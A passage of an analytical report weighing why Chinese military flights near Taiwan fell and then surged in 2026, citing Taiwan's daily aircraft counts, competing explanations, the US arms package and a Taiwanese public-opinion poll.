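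The flights also increased before the Shenzhen summit. On 3 November Taiwan reported 49 aircraft in 24 hours, the most on any day of 2026 up to then, and 31 of them had crossed the median line of the strait. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports that China carried out four joint combat readiness patrols, which combine aircraft and ships, during the month, though the summit passed quietly.

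According to Taiwan's Central News Agency, the South China Morning Post attributed the fall in flights partly to better relations between Trump and Xi, but also to unofficial contacts between Beijing and Taipei, the anti-corruption purge in China's armed forces and a change of strategy towards the island. Any of these other causes could reduce flights without making China less willing to attack.

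The timing does not show what effect the arms package had on Chinese flights either. The fall in flights was well under way before Trump called the package a negotiating chip in May, and the November surge came while he was still holding it back. There were also far fewer flights in the year after Washington's largest ever arms sale to Taiwan than in the year before it, which is evidence against the idea that a big sale must bring a lasting rise in air activity. However, Beijing might have sent more aircraft if Trump had approved the next package.

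The summits did not persuade most people in Taiwan that they were safer. In the institute's poll at the end of May, more respondents than in March thought US–China relations had improved, but only 5.9% expected Chinese military pressure to ease, while 79.1% expected it to stay the same or grow. Chen Ying-hsuan, an analyst at the institute, concluded that the public sees Beijing's pressure as independent of what the two leaders agree (Su, 2026, *Public sees no easing in pressure from China*).

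Fewer flights would also be consistent with both sides of the deterrence argument. Beijing may be flying less because reassurance has given it more hope of a peaceful outcome or, if Trump's critics are right, because negotiation is getting it what it wants more easily.
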